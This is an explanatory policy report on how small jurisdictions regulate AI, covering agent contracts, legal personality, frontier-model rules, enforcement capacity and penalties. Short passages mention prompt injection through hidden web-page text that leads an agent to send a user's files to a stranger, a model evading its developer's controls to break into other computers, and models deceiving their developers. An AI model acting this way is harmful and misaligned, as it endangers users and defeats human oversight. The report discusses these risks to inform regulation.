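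| Law | Who is bound by the order for 2,000 tins? | Who is bound by the harsh terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary common law | The shop, unless the supplier knew of the mistake or, in some places, should have known | Usually the shop |
| Model law without Article 8 | The shop, with the same exceptions as under ordinary law | Usually the shop |
| Model law with Article 8 | The shop, unless it could not have expected the order and the supplier should have realised | Usually the shop |
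| Kazakhstan's AI law | Not covered; the Civil Code decides | Not covered; the Civil Code decides |

The shop might try to recover its loss from the agent's provider. That claim depends on the subscription agreement, which probably limits the provider's liability. The cheapest protection is a spending limit. The agent's software must enforce it before sending an order, because a supplier that does not know about the limit can usually hold the shop to whatever the agent ordered.

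### Legal personality for AI

A more radical solution would be to make the AI agent a legal person, so that the agent was the party to the contract. Companies are already legal persons, although they are not human. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, discussed the idea in its paper *AI and the Law* without recommending it. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission was not convinced that any current system was advanced enough, but expected the option to attract more attention as AI improves.

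The commission gave three arguments for granting AI systems legal personality. Personality could fill gaps where nobody is clearly liable, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities, and give the systems a reason to avoid liability. The last argument works only if an AI system would care about losing money or being sanctioned, which depends on how its developers trained it. The first argument is better, but for contracts the model law already fills the gap by attributing the agent's actions to its user.

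The main argument against giving AI agents legal personhood is that companies could use them to avoid liability. A business could let an agent with no money sign its riskiest contracts, then owe nothing if they went wrong. To prevent this, the law would have to require each agent to hold enough assets or insurance to pay its debts. The state would also need ways to identify agents, which users can copy or delete in seconds, and to punish any that committed crimes. Courts would have to decide what standard of care to apply to an AI system that is better than a human professional at some things and worse at others.

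In the paint example, giving the agent legal personality would do little to limit the shop's liability. The supplier could claim only from the agent, so a sensible supplier would refuse to deal with it unless the shop guaranteed payment, which would make the shop liable again. A business that wants to limit its losses can already set up an ordinary company, put money into it and let an AI agent place the company's orders. The company's directors keep their duties, and anyone can check the company register to see whom they are dealing with.

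Estonia's advisers rejected legal personality for AI in 2019, and UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools without it. Small financial centres may be more tempted to grant it, because they compete to offer new kinds of legal entity. Jersey consulted in 2024 on whether to create one for decentralised autonomous organisations, which run largely through software on a blockchain. A territory that went further and registered AI agents as persons might earn fees from foreign users, but courts elsewhere would not have to recognise that status. Suppliers that could not collect what they were owed would probably blame the territory.

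## Frontier models developed in other countries

Contract law can settle the paint order because the shop is local. The agent that placed the order probably runs on a frontier model from the United States or China. The developer trained and tested the model, and may have used it internally, before anyone in the shop's jurisdiction could try it. How much a small government can do about such a model depends on where the danger arises.

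Some harm comes from how people use a model locally. A landlord may let a model that works properly reject tenants without checking its reasons, or a fraudster may use one to imitate a customer's voice. Other harm comes from a defect in the model itself. Many models can mistake text hidden in a web page for instructions, so an agent that reads the page may send its user's files to a stranger. Customers in every country face this flaw, and only the developer can fix it.

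A model can also be dangerous before its developer releases it. Thieves might copy its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, or the model might evade the company's controls and break into other computers. Either could lead to an attack on a bank in George Town, even if nobody in the Cayman Islands had ever used the model.

### Rules for local users and public buyers

Duties on deployers work best against harm from local use. They also limit the damage from a defective model, since a regulator can require a bank, for example, to install updates promptly and be able to operate without the model. They cannot make the developer fix anything, and they do nothing to prevent an accident in a foreign laboratory.

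Connecticut, a US state of about 3.7 million people, regulates the use of AI companions, chatbots that keep up a relationship with their users. From 1 January 2027, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires operators to detect signs of suicidal intent, refer those users to help and stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. These duties depend on where the user is, so they also cover operators based elsewhere. But the Act exempts a company that supplies the underlying model unless it alone decides how people will use it.

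Governments can also set terms as customers. A health service can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool unless the supplier provides test results and promises to report serious faults. This needs no new statute, and a supplier that refuses loses the sale. The Cayman civil service already requires a review before departments buy AI, and could add such terms. A ministry that wants a few hundred licences for a global product has little bargaining power, although it might be able to join a larger neighbour's purchasing contract. Purchasing terms also protect only public services, so a private bank's customers gain nothing unless the bank negotiates similar terms.

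### Conditions on market access

A statute can forbid a foreign company to supply a model unless it appoints a local representative, registers or hands over test results. If the company has no local assets from which to collect a fine, the remaining sanction is to block the service. Residents can get around a block with a virtual private network, and if a model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it and run it at home.

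A developer can also withdraw from a small jurisdiction. If one in ten of the Isle of Man's 85,000 residents paid £20 a month, the developer would earn about £2 million a year there. The cost of lawyers and a representative, along with the risk of fines, could easily make that market unattractive.

The best-known withdrawals involve larger jurisdictions. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle both images and text, from companies based in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT at launch in Hong Kong, which has about 7.5 million people, though not because of any Hong Kong AI law.

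The Italian case shows that an older data law can make a developer change its product, but Italy has 59 million people and shares that law with the rest of the EU. The same order from an Isle of Man regulator would have the same legal basis but put much less commercial pressure on the developer. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer leaving a small jurisdiction because of that jurisdiction's own AI law, but there have been few chances to see one, because such laws are new and Kazakhstan's is unclear about foreign suppliers.

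If a government asks only for documents that a developer already publishes elsewhere, the developer has little reason to leave the market. The government also gains little, because its officials could read those documents online.

Small jurisdictions may benefit from stricter rules elsewhere without doing anything. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as a set with shared definitions. California's law covers transparency, New York's adds incident reports and an oversight office, and Illinois's, signed in July 2026, adds independent audits. The centre expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Dhruv Jain, a consultant interviewed by S&P Global (2026), similarly sees multinational companies adopting the strictest standard.

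This is more plausible for testing than for product features. A developer that tests a model once before release has tested it for users in Douglas too, but a company can easily vary the features it offers by region, as Meta's decision in 2024 shows.

### Safety institutes and treaties

According to Morrey, the Isle of Man's National AI Office is developing partnerships with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), AI Singapore and OECD bodies. The UK institute examines some models before release, which Manx officials could not do themselves, but the office is unlikely to get better access than developers give the institute. AI Singapore is a national research and training programme, not a regulator.

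These partnerships could give the island training, test methods and advice. Their stated aim is alignment with international standards. The island would benefit more if the institute promised to warn it promptly of any flaw it finds in a system that Manx banks or hospitals use, but the institute could promise this only if its agreements with developers allowed it to share the information.

A treaty constrains a foreign developer only through that developer's own government. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, so a small state that joins it takes on obligations without affecting the laboratories that build the leading models.

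### Central supervision in the EU

Small EU members have much more influence over foreign developers because they act through the bloc. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27 states. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, its powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information is itself punishable. The office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

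These rules took effect in stages:

- February 2025: bans on practices such as social scoring.
- August 2025: duties on providers of general-purpose models, although models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on those providers, which Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, distinguishes from the duties that had started a year earlier.
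- 2 December 2026: a ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent or child sexual abuse material.

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes a model poses if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed a code of practice on meeting the Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

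Malta and Estonia therefore do not need their own teams to evaluate frontier models. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's data protection regulator has had to lead privacy cases against some of the world's largest firms on behalf of the whole EU. The AI Act does not give Ireland a similar role for general-purpose models. If a Maltese authority investigating a high-risk system cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

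In return, a member state depends on the European Commission to act, because it cannot fine a model's provider itself under these provisions. The Commission has at least been willing to use its powers under an older law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over its Grok chatbot after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security.

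Central supervision of models is weakest before release. The AI Act's duties on models generally depend on the provider putting the model on the EU market, so the AI Office has much less power over a model that a company uses only internally in California. The Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands cannot call on the office at all.

### Connecticut's frontier rules

Connecticut's law does apply before release, although it asks very little of developers. The state enacted it on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Hunton. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* counts 39 sections, with starting dates from October 2026 to January 2028. Section 2, on frontier models, took effect on 1 October. It covers:

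- frontier developers, meaning anyone doing business in the state who trains, or intends to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning;
- large frontier developers, which together with affiliated companies had revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year;
- covered employees, whose work is to assess, manage or address specified dangers, including theft of model weights, loss of control and a model deceiving its developer.

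The section concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model either giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

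The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the section as whistleblower protection. No frontier developer may have a rule, policy or contract that lets it punish any employee for reports that the state's general whistleblower statute already protects. That older statute mainly covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to a public body. For covered employees, the section also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. This matters because the state does not require developers to test their models, so releasing an untested one may be legal.

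The section prohibits rules and contracts that allow retaliation, which is narrower than the ban on retaliation described in the law firm Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*. An employer that dismissed someone without relying on such a rule or contract could argue that it had not broken this section, though it might still have broken the older statute.

By 1 January 2027, large developers must also let covered employees report such dangers anonymously within the company, and must tell them how the company is responding. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, unless a report accuses them of wrongdoing. Developers must inform covered employees of their rights. The attorney general can seek a court order or a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The court order is the more serious threat,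 because an appeal does not suspend it.

Kilpatrick notes that Connecticut, unlike California, does not require safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports. Section 2 also does not require developers to send the state any information. Most leading American developers are based in California, and courts usually presume that a state's statute does not govern conduct outside that state. A researcher in San Francisco may therefore have to rely on California law, even if their employer sells its chatbot in Connecticut.

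Colorado legislators considered a separate bill to protect whistleblowers at AI developers. Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told S&P Global that the bill drew criticism for covering only a narrow group of developers, but that stand-alone laws are easier to update. Connecticut's section 2 covers a similarly narrow group, although the Act as a whole is broad.

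### Federal proposals to override state laws

In the United States, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a broad block on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, minimally burdensome national standard.

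In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state's statute by order, but Colorado's experience suggests that lawsuits and the loss of federal money can still persuade a state to change its law.

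A draft bill of 4 June by two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also contained federal whistleblower protections, so employees would not have lost the state protections without a replacement.

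Their July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate deployers, protect children and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but not Connecticut's.

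Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so most of Connecticut's section 2 would probably survive. The developer's duty to update employees who report a danger is less secure. The bill defines transparency to include disclosure to any "other person" of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and a developer could argue that this covers those updates.

The bill would also give Connecticut more than it would take away. A state attorney general could opt in to receive audit and incident reports, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Connecticut's own law doesn't provide for such reports, and its maximum penalty is one-thousandth as large. Giving up the right to write its own rules in these areas could be worthwhile for a small state, as long as the federal rules stay strong.

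The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will need to reintroduce any version in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. As of early December 2026, Connecticut's section 2 remains in force.

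### Duties that older law does not contain

Existing law adapts well to harm from the local use of AI. Courts can also deal with some defective models after they cause harm, by deciding that a careful developer would have tested for the flaw. But a court cannot use negligence law to make every developer test its next model, or to set up an office that receives warnings. Some older statutes impose similar duties on other industries, but extending them to frontier developers would require new legislation.

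| Duty on a frontier developer | Nearest older rule | What a small government could do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Approval of medicines and aircraft | Check that a test took place, but rarely judge its quality |
| Publish a safety plan | Companies' risk reports to investors | Use it when choosing suppliers |
| Report serious incidents | Notices of data breaches and cyberattacks | Warn local users and suspend public use |
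| Commission an independent audit | Audits of company accounts | Require a satisfactory audit before buying |
| Protect staff who report dangers | General whistleblower law | Protect staff who work locally |

Receiving information is useful only if someone can act on it. If a developer reported that its unreleased model had found a way into a widely used file-transfer program, Manx officials could not repeat the experiment, but they could tell banks and the hospital to update the program that afternoon. They would need a contact who answers at weekends and a list of which organisations use which software.

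A short incident notice that names the affected software and the remedy would be much more useful to a small government than a confidential 200-page evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Such a government has few people who could assess the evaluation, and a small office would have to protect a document that criminals or foreign governments might want.

The FRONTIER Act's opt-in for attorneys general would let a small state receive reports without running its own testing regime. Only federal officials and participating states would receive these reports, so foreign governments would have to negotiate their own arrangement or wait for a public warning. The Act would also let the US Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. If a local hospital or bank relied on that model, the suspension might protect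 its patients or customers but immediately leave the hospital or bank without a working system.

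## Staff, money and penalties for enforcement

A warning about a faulty model, or a law against harmful uses of AI, achieves little unless someone can act on it. Enforcement capacity has five parts, and the figures for smaller jurisdictions are modest in all of them:

- Staff: the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which leads on AI in an EU state of about 570,000 people, had 44 employees in 2025.
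- Expertise: about 16 of those 44 worked in technical or specialised roles.
- Money: the Isle of Man's Information Commissioner has an income of roughly £720,000 a year.
- Investigative powers: authorities enforcing the EU AI Act can demand a high-risk system's documents and training data, and in some cases its source code.
- Penalties: a large company in Kazakhstan pays 432,500 tenge for a first offence under the AI rules, or less than $900 at an assumed 500 tenge to the dollar.

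Inadequate staff, money or penalties can make an authority's other resources and powers ineffective. An authority with no engineer gains nothing from a right to read source code, and a skilled investigator achieves little if the company can easily afford the fine.

### Unenforced laws and laws that people obey anyway

If nobody has paid a fine under an AI law, officials may be ignoring the law, or companies may be complying without enforcement. Many firms obey rules that no inspector checks because a customer, an insurer or a parent company requires it. Companies may also already do what the law requires for unrelated reasons. Ismet's *Kazakhstan Introduces Mandatory Labeling for AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites officials as saying that many major AI platforms, such as Google's Gemini, already label content automatically. Images from these platforms probably carry the same label in countries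 that do not require one.

A small government can find out which explanation is right at little cost. Suppose officials collect 200 AI-made adverts at home and 200 in a neighbouring country without a labelling rule. If 180 carry a label in both places, the platforms are labelling adverts regardless of the law. If 180 are labelled at home and 80 next door, the law is probably having an effect, even without fines. If only 80 are labelled in each place, companies are ignoring the law.

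Complaints are a weaker guide, especially in a small jurisdiction. A nurse who thinks the hospital's rota software discriminates may keep quiet if there is no other hospital to work for, so a regulator cannot treat a low number of complaints as evidence that little is going wrong.

### What a team of ten costs each resident

Suppose an AI regulator needs at least ten people, including lawyers, engineers, investigators and someone to answer complaints, and costs €1 million a year. A country with a smaller population would still need that minimum, so it would pay more per resident.

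| Jurisdiction | Residents | Cost per resident | Officials per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isle of Man | 84,975 | €11.77 | 118 |
| Cayman Islands | 90,577 | €11.04 | 110 |
| Malta | about 570,000 | €1.75 | 18 |
| Estonia | about 1.4 million | €0.71 | 7 |
| Ireland | about 5.4 million | €0.19 | 2 |
| Kazakhstan | 20,499,822 | €0.05 | 0.5 |

If the Cayman Islands spent the same five cents per resident as Kazakhstan, it would have about €4,400 a year, enough to pay one official for a little over two weeks. Five cents is somewhat too low for Kazakhstan itself. Salaries there are lower, but ten people could not supervise every company in a country of 20 million.

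The Cayman Islands can afford €11 per resident, but finding staff is harder. A ten-person team there would be equivalent, per resident, to more than 2,200 AI officials in Kazakhstan. The territory's banks and law firms want the same engineers and lawyers and can usually pay more. Recruits from abroad may leave after a few years and take most of the office's experience with them.

### Sharing the team with an existing regulator

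An existing regulator already has a director, an accounts department, lawyers and a complaints desk. If sharing these cut the AI team from ten people to four, the cost would fall to €400,000, or about €4.40 per Cayman resident. The same change would save Kazakhstan three cents per person, so sharing appeals much more to small places.

Even four more staff would be a large addition for some regulators. They would cost about £350,000, which is nearly half the income of the Isle of Man's Information Commissioner.

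Housing an AI team in an existing regulator saves money but has drawbacks. A regulator with a backlog of data-protection complaints may put AI work last. A government can reduce this risk by giving the team its own budget line and requiring it to publish how many cases it opens. A team of four also loses a quarter of its staff when one person resigns. A financial regulator is used to asking whether a bank is sound and may pay less attention to whether the bank's software treats borrowers fairly.

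Neighbouring jurisdictions can share a team instead. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man together have about 255,000 people, so a joint team of ten would cost each resident about €4. Jersey and Guernsey shared one data-protection commissioner until 2018. A joint team would need powers under each island's law and a rule on whose cases come first, and politicians on one island might object to paying for an investigation on another.

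Looser cooperation is easier to arrange. Malta has an agreement with Cyprus's Digital Security Authority to exchange information on AI and cybersecurity, but it does not give either country more investigators.

### Malta's single lead authority

Malta has given most of its AI supervision to one agency. The Government of Malta's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations, 2025* (2025) make the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a body created under a 2018 technology law, the default market surveillance authority and the country's contact point for the EU AI Act. The Authority also approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems, after the National Accreditation Board has assessed them.

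The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 records a 37.5 per cent rise in staff, from 32 to 44. But these staff also supervise cybersecurity certification and data-sharing rules, run the country's first national supercomputer and are preparing its digital identity wallet. In 2025 the authority also funded 23 digital-skills courses and taught robotics at 30 summer-school centres. It spent €2.5 million on AI that year, but this included grant schemes, events and professional fees, so it is a poor measure of spending on enforcement.

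Some of these jobs also conflict. The authority's innovation hub supported 57 start-ups in 2025, up from seven the year before. Officials who have helped a company build its product may later have to order it off the market. Malta could reduce the risk by assigning support and enforcement to different staff, though that is difficult with 16 specialists.

A single authority makes it easier for companies and the public to know whom to ask. Malta's authority has an AI helpdesk and held more than 15 information sessions in 2025. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who suspects a breach has been able to complain to it. It can call on the EU's scientific panel for help with enforcement, which the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands cannot do. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, so Malta can concentrate on the systems built on them.

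Even Malta divides enforcement among several bodies. Ganado Advocates' *Malta's AI Act Framework* explains that the Information and Data Protection Commissioner supervises high-risk AI in biometrics, policing, border control and the courts, and enforces the rules on prohibited practices. The innovation authority must also coordinate with the financial regulator over banks. A Maltese bank that uses face recognition could therefore have to deal with all three.

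Malta's penalties are large by local standards. The authority can fine a company up to €350,000 or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can add €12,000 for each day a breach continues. The EU Act allows up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover for prohibited practices. The Maltese regulations say they do not affect the EU's penalty provisions, but do not make clear whether the authority can impose those higher amounts.

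Public bodies face much smaller penalties than companies, with a maximum of €50,000 for each breach and €50 a day after that. The daily penalty for a company is 240 times higher. A low limit is defensible because fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another. But in a small country the government is often the biggest user of high-risk AI. A hospital could leave a fault uncorrected for a year and owe only €18,250 in daily penalties, so an order to stop using the system would matter more.

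The authority must also start proceedings within two years of the alleged breach, even if the breach is discovered later. This is a short period for a small office investigating faults that can stay hidden for years. If a provider makes a false statement about its testing in January 2028 and a whistleblower reveals it in March 2030, the authority may be too late.

### Ireland's fifteen authorities

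Ireland has spread enforcement among regulators that already know their sectors, including the central bank, the media regulator, the railway regulator and the Data Protection Commission. The Irish Times (2026) put the number of authorities at 15 in August.

Ireland's president signed the country's 2026 bill into law on 21 July. Legislators had passed it without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law* (2026). The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought it into force on 31 July, except for two parts of one definition. The government planned further legislation for the autumn, partly to reflect the EU's changes to the AI Act.

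Under the Act, the authorities can start with notices, move on to bans and seizures, and finally impose fines or prosecute, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). Independent adjudicators and the courts provide a check on the formal sanctions.

Dividing enforcement among several authorities multiplies the fixed cost. Parliamentary researchers Lynch and Davis (2026) point out in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that the EU Act requires every national authority to have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and technical standards. If Ireland's 15 authorities each hired two specialists at €100,000 a year, the country would spend €3 million a year, or about 55 cents per resident. On the Isle of Man, the same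 30 people would cost about €35 per resident.

Ireland's new AI Office coordinates the authorities and helps them get technical expertise. Lynch and Davis suggest that this help may be meant to satisfy the EU's staffing requirement. It could work well for the railway regulator, which may see one AI case a year and has little reason to employ its own data scientist. It will work less well if several authorities need the same expert at the same time.

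The office needs ministers' approval to hire staff. The Act makes it independent but lets the enterprise minister direct it to follow government policy on AI. This power does not cover fines, adjudication, or the office's work in coordinating regulators and finding them experts. The office must also promote AI innovation, which conflicts with its enforcement role. The conflict is milder than Malta's because the sector regulators do most of the enforcement.

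Some of those regulators have conflicts of interest. The Health Service Executive, for example, runs Ireland's public hospitals and may have to supervise systems that its own staff use.

Nobody had published an analysis of the bill's costs and effects when Lynch and Davis briefed legislators on 23 June, four weeks before it became law. Legislators therefore had little basis for judging whether 15 authorities could enforce it. Spain, a much larger country, chose a dedicated AI supervision agency.

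### The Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man

The Cayman Islands plan to use regulators they already have. Deasey-Weinstein wants to build AI oversight into the work of the financial regulator, which already supervises firms according to risk, and the Office of the Ombudsman, which handles cross-border compliance. She says the territory has the advantage of speed, because officials can bring every relevant decision-maker into one room and can test and revise an approach within months.

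The financial regulator licenses the territory's main industry, and the Ombudsman enforces the data-protection law and investigates complaints about government. Together they could deal with a bank's loan-scoring software and a ministry's automated decisions. Neither is an obvious place to report an accident in which a port crane's AI software drops a container. Unless the territory gave such cases to a safety inspector, nobody would check the software until someone was hurt.

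The plan also depends on training and money that the territory has not yet publicly committed. A banking supervisor who understands risk still has to learn how to test a model for bias. Hiring one specialist to serve both bodies would cost about €1.10 per resident under the earlier assumptions.

In the Isle of Man, a National AI Office is building a guidance hub, and the Information Commissioner enforces data-protection law. Because the island has no AI statute, the AI Office has no AI-specific duties to enforce. The commissioner has enforcement powers but says it has too few resources.

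In a 2025 consultation on fees, the Isle of Man Information Commissioner reported that reviews in 2023 and 2024 had found the office under-resourced. The office had staffing problems and backlogs in many areas and could not offer guidance proactively. The island's approach to AI depends heavily on that guidance.

Registration fees were expected to bring in £152,000 in 2025/26, or 21 per cent of the office's income, with nearly all the rest coming from government. That implies a total of about £720,000, or £8.50 per resident. The money also pays for work on freedom of information, unsolicited marketing and whistleblowing. The office had 3,202 registered organisations in July 2025 and would have to complete about six inspections a week to inspect each one once in ten years.

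The Treasury has since added £250,000 to the office's budget. The commissioner also proposed replacing the flat £50 renewal fee with charges of £75 to £2,400, depending on staff numbers, and charging the public sector £300,000 a year. The larger fees would help, but the public-sector charge is still government money, so it would give the commissioner less independence than private-sector fees would. Any change needs Tynwald's approval.

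Staff numbers are also a poor measure of AI risk. Under the proposal, a five-person company that runs face-recognition cameras for every supermarket on the island would pay £75, while a cleaning firm with 60 employees would pay £2,400. A surcharge for high-risk uses would be fairer. Jersey already charges some financial firms extra if they handle especially sensitive data.

| | Malta | Ireland | Cayman Islands | Isle of Man |
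|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises AI | One lead authority, plus the data-protection commissioner | 15 authorities, with an AI Office to coordinate them | Planned: financial regulator and Ombudsman | Information Commissioner, with guidance from a National AI Office |
| Law they enforce | EU AI Act | EU AI Act | Existing financial and data-protection law | Existing data-protection law |
| Main advantage | One place to ask and complain | Knowledge of each sector | Little new overhead and quick decisions | Uses powers already in force |
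| Main weakness | Many other jobs, some in conflict | Every authority needs AI skills | Little cover outside finance, government and personal data | Backlogs, and no cover outside personal data |

Malta's design suits a place that has to enforce a full AI act with few specialists. Ireland's works only in a country with enough established regulators to share the work. For an island with no AI act, the Cayman plan is the most realistic, provided someone lists the harms that neither regulator has the power to address and assigns each to a named official.

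### Larger states missed the deadline too

Small size does not fully explain weak enforcement. EU members had to name their AI authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the official list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27. Only 12 members have about six million people or fewer, so at least seven of the 19 missing states were larger.

The list is an imperfect measure because a state may have chosen its authorities without completing the entry for its contact point. Deasey-Weinstein also reports that many member states missed the deadline for appointing the authorities.

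EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI Act authorities and set national rules on penalties. Ireland named its first authorities on 29 July 2025, but its national Act, which was needed for penalties, arrived almost a year late. A country can therefore have an authority long before that authority can impose penalties. Malta's innovation authority describes the country as the first member state to publish legislation fully implementing the AI Act, but the regulations appeared on 10 October 2025, ten weeks after the deadline.

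The delays suggest that political agreement and legislative time matter as well as money. Germany and France can easily afford ten specialists, but they have more ministries and regulators to argue over who should employ them. A small government can settle that argument faster, as Malta did, but then has the harder task of filling the posts.

### What Kazakhstan's fines deter

Kazakhstan added Article 641-1 to its Code of Administrative Offences to punish breaches of the AI rules. Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes two offences. One is misleading people by not telling them that AI produced some content. The other is using AI in a way that harms people's health or well-being or creates false, discriminatory or otherwise harmful information.

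The fines are multiples of a monthly calculation unit, which the state uses to set fines and benefits. The unit is worth 4,325 tenge in 2026.

| Offender | First offence | Repeat offence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 units (64,875 tenge, about $130) | 30 units (129,750 tenge, about $260) |
| Small business or non-profit | 20 units (86,500 tenge, about $170) | 50 units (216,250 tenge, about $430) |
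| Medium-sized business | 30 units (129,750 tenge, about $260) | 70 units (302,750 tenge, about $610) |
| Large business | 100 units (432,500 tenge, about $870) | 200 units (865,000 tenge, about $1,730) |

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a large retailer saves 3 million tenge a year by not checking and labelling its AI-made adverts. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the expected fine for a first offence is 43,250 tenge, less than 2 per cent of the saving. At that detection rate, the fine would have to be 30 million tenge, or nearly 7,000 units, for the expected fine to equal the saving.

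Catching every offender would not be enough either, because a first fine is only about one-seventh of the saving. Inspectors would have to win four cases against the retailer in a year, one at the first-offence rate and three at the repeat rate, before the fines exceeded the 3 million tenge saving. The total in fines therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors treat each unlabelled advert as a separate offence.

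The scale of fines is also much harder on individuals than on large companies. A large company pays less than seven times as much as a blogger for the same first offence, although its income may be many thousands of times higher. Malta's maximum fine for a company is more than 400 times Kazakhstan's first fine for a large business, and it rises further with turnover.

Suspension is a more serious threat than fines. Ismet reports that after a repeat violation within a year, the authorities can in some cases suspend or ban an AI system. If the retailer's sales assistant brings in 2 million tenge of profit a day, a two-day suspension costs more than all four fines. But the authorities must first catch the company twice. Suspending a foreign supplier's system means blocking its service, which also hurts the local firms that depend on it.

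As Ulitin describes them, neither offence covers an owner who fails to assess a system's risks, although the duty to do so was the strongest reason for having a separate law. An owner who ignores that duty may pay nothing under Article 641-1 until the system causes harm or misleads someone. A modest fine for failing to produce a risk assessment on request would be cheap to enforce, since an official could check for the document by email.

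The two accounts of the law also differ on who is liable for a missing label. Ulitin says the article covers owners and users of AI, while Ismet says owners are responsible and ordinary users run little risk. A clinic or shop that rents a foreign system needs to know which account is right.

### Cases so far, and the record of data-protection law

There is no well-documented fine under Article 641-1, or under any other small jurisdiction's AI law. The lack of documented fines is only weak evidence that officials are ignoring these laws. Kazakhstan's law has applied for less than eleven months, and newspapers rarely report a $170 fine on a small business. Elsewhere there has been little to enforce. Colorado's act has not taken effect, Taiwan's law puts no duties on companies, and El Salvador gave existing systems until September 2026 to register.

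Data-protection law was also slow to produce cases. The EU's GDPR took effect in May 2018, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not fine a large technology company in a cross-border case until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. The commission has since imposed some of the largest fines in Europe, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023. Companies have appealed many of these decisions, so the state has collected only a small part of the money. Few other small regulators have had firms of that size to pursue.

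Malta and the Isle of Man are better guides to what a small regulator can do. In 2022 Malta's data-protection commissioner fined a local software company, C-Planet, €65,000 for exposing the personal details of more than 330,000 voters, or about 20 cents per person. That year the Manx commissioner announced a penalty of about £170,000 against Manx Care, the island's health service, after an email exposed a patient's confidential information. An office with backlogs can still act against a local organisation when the breach is serious and the facts are clear.

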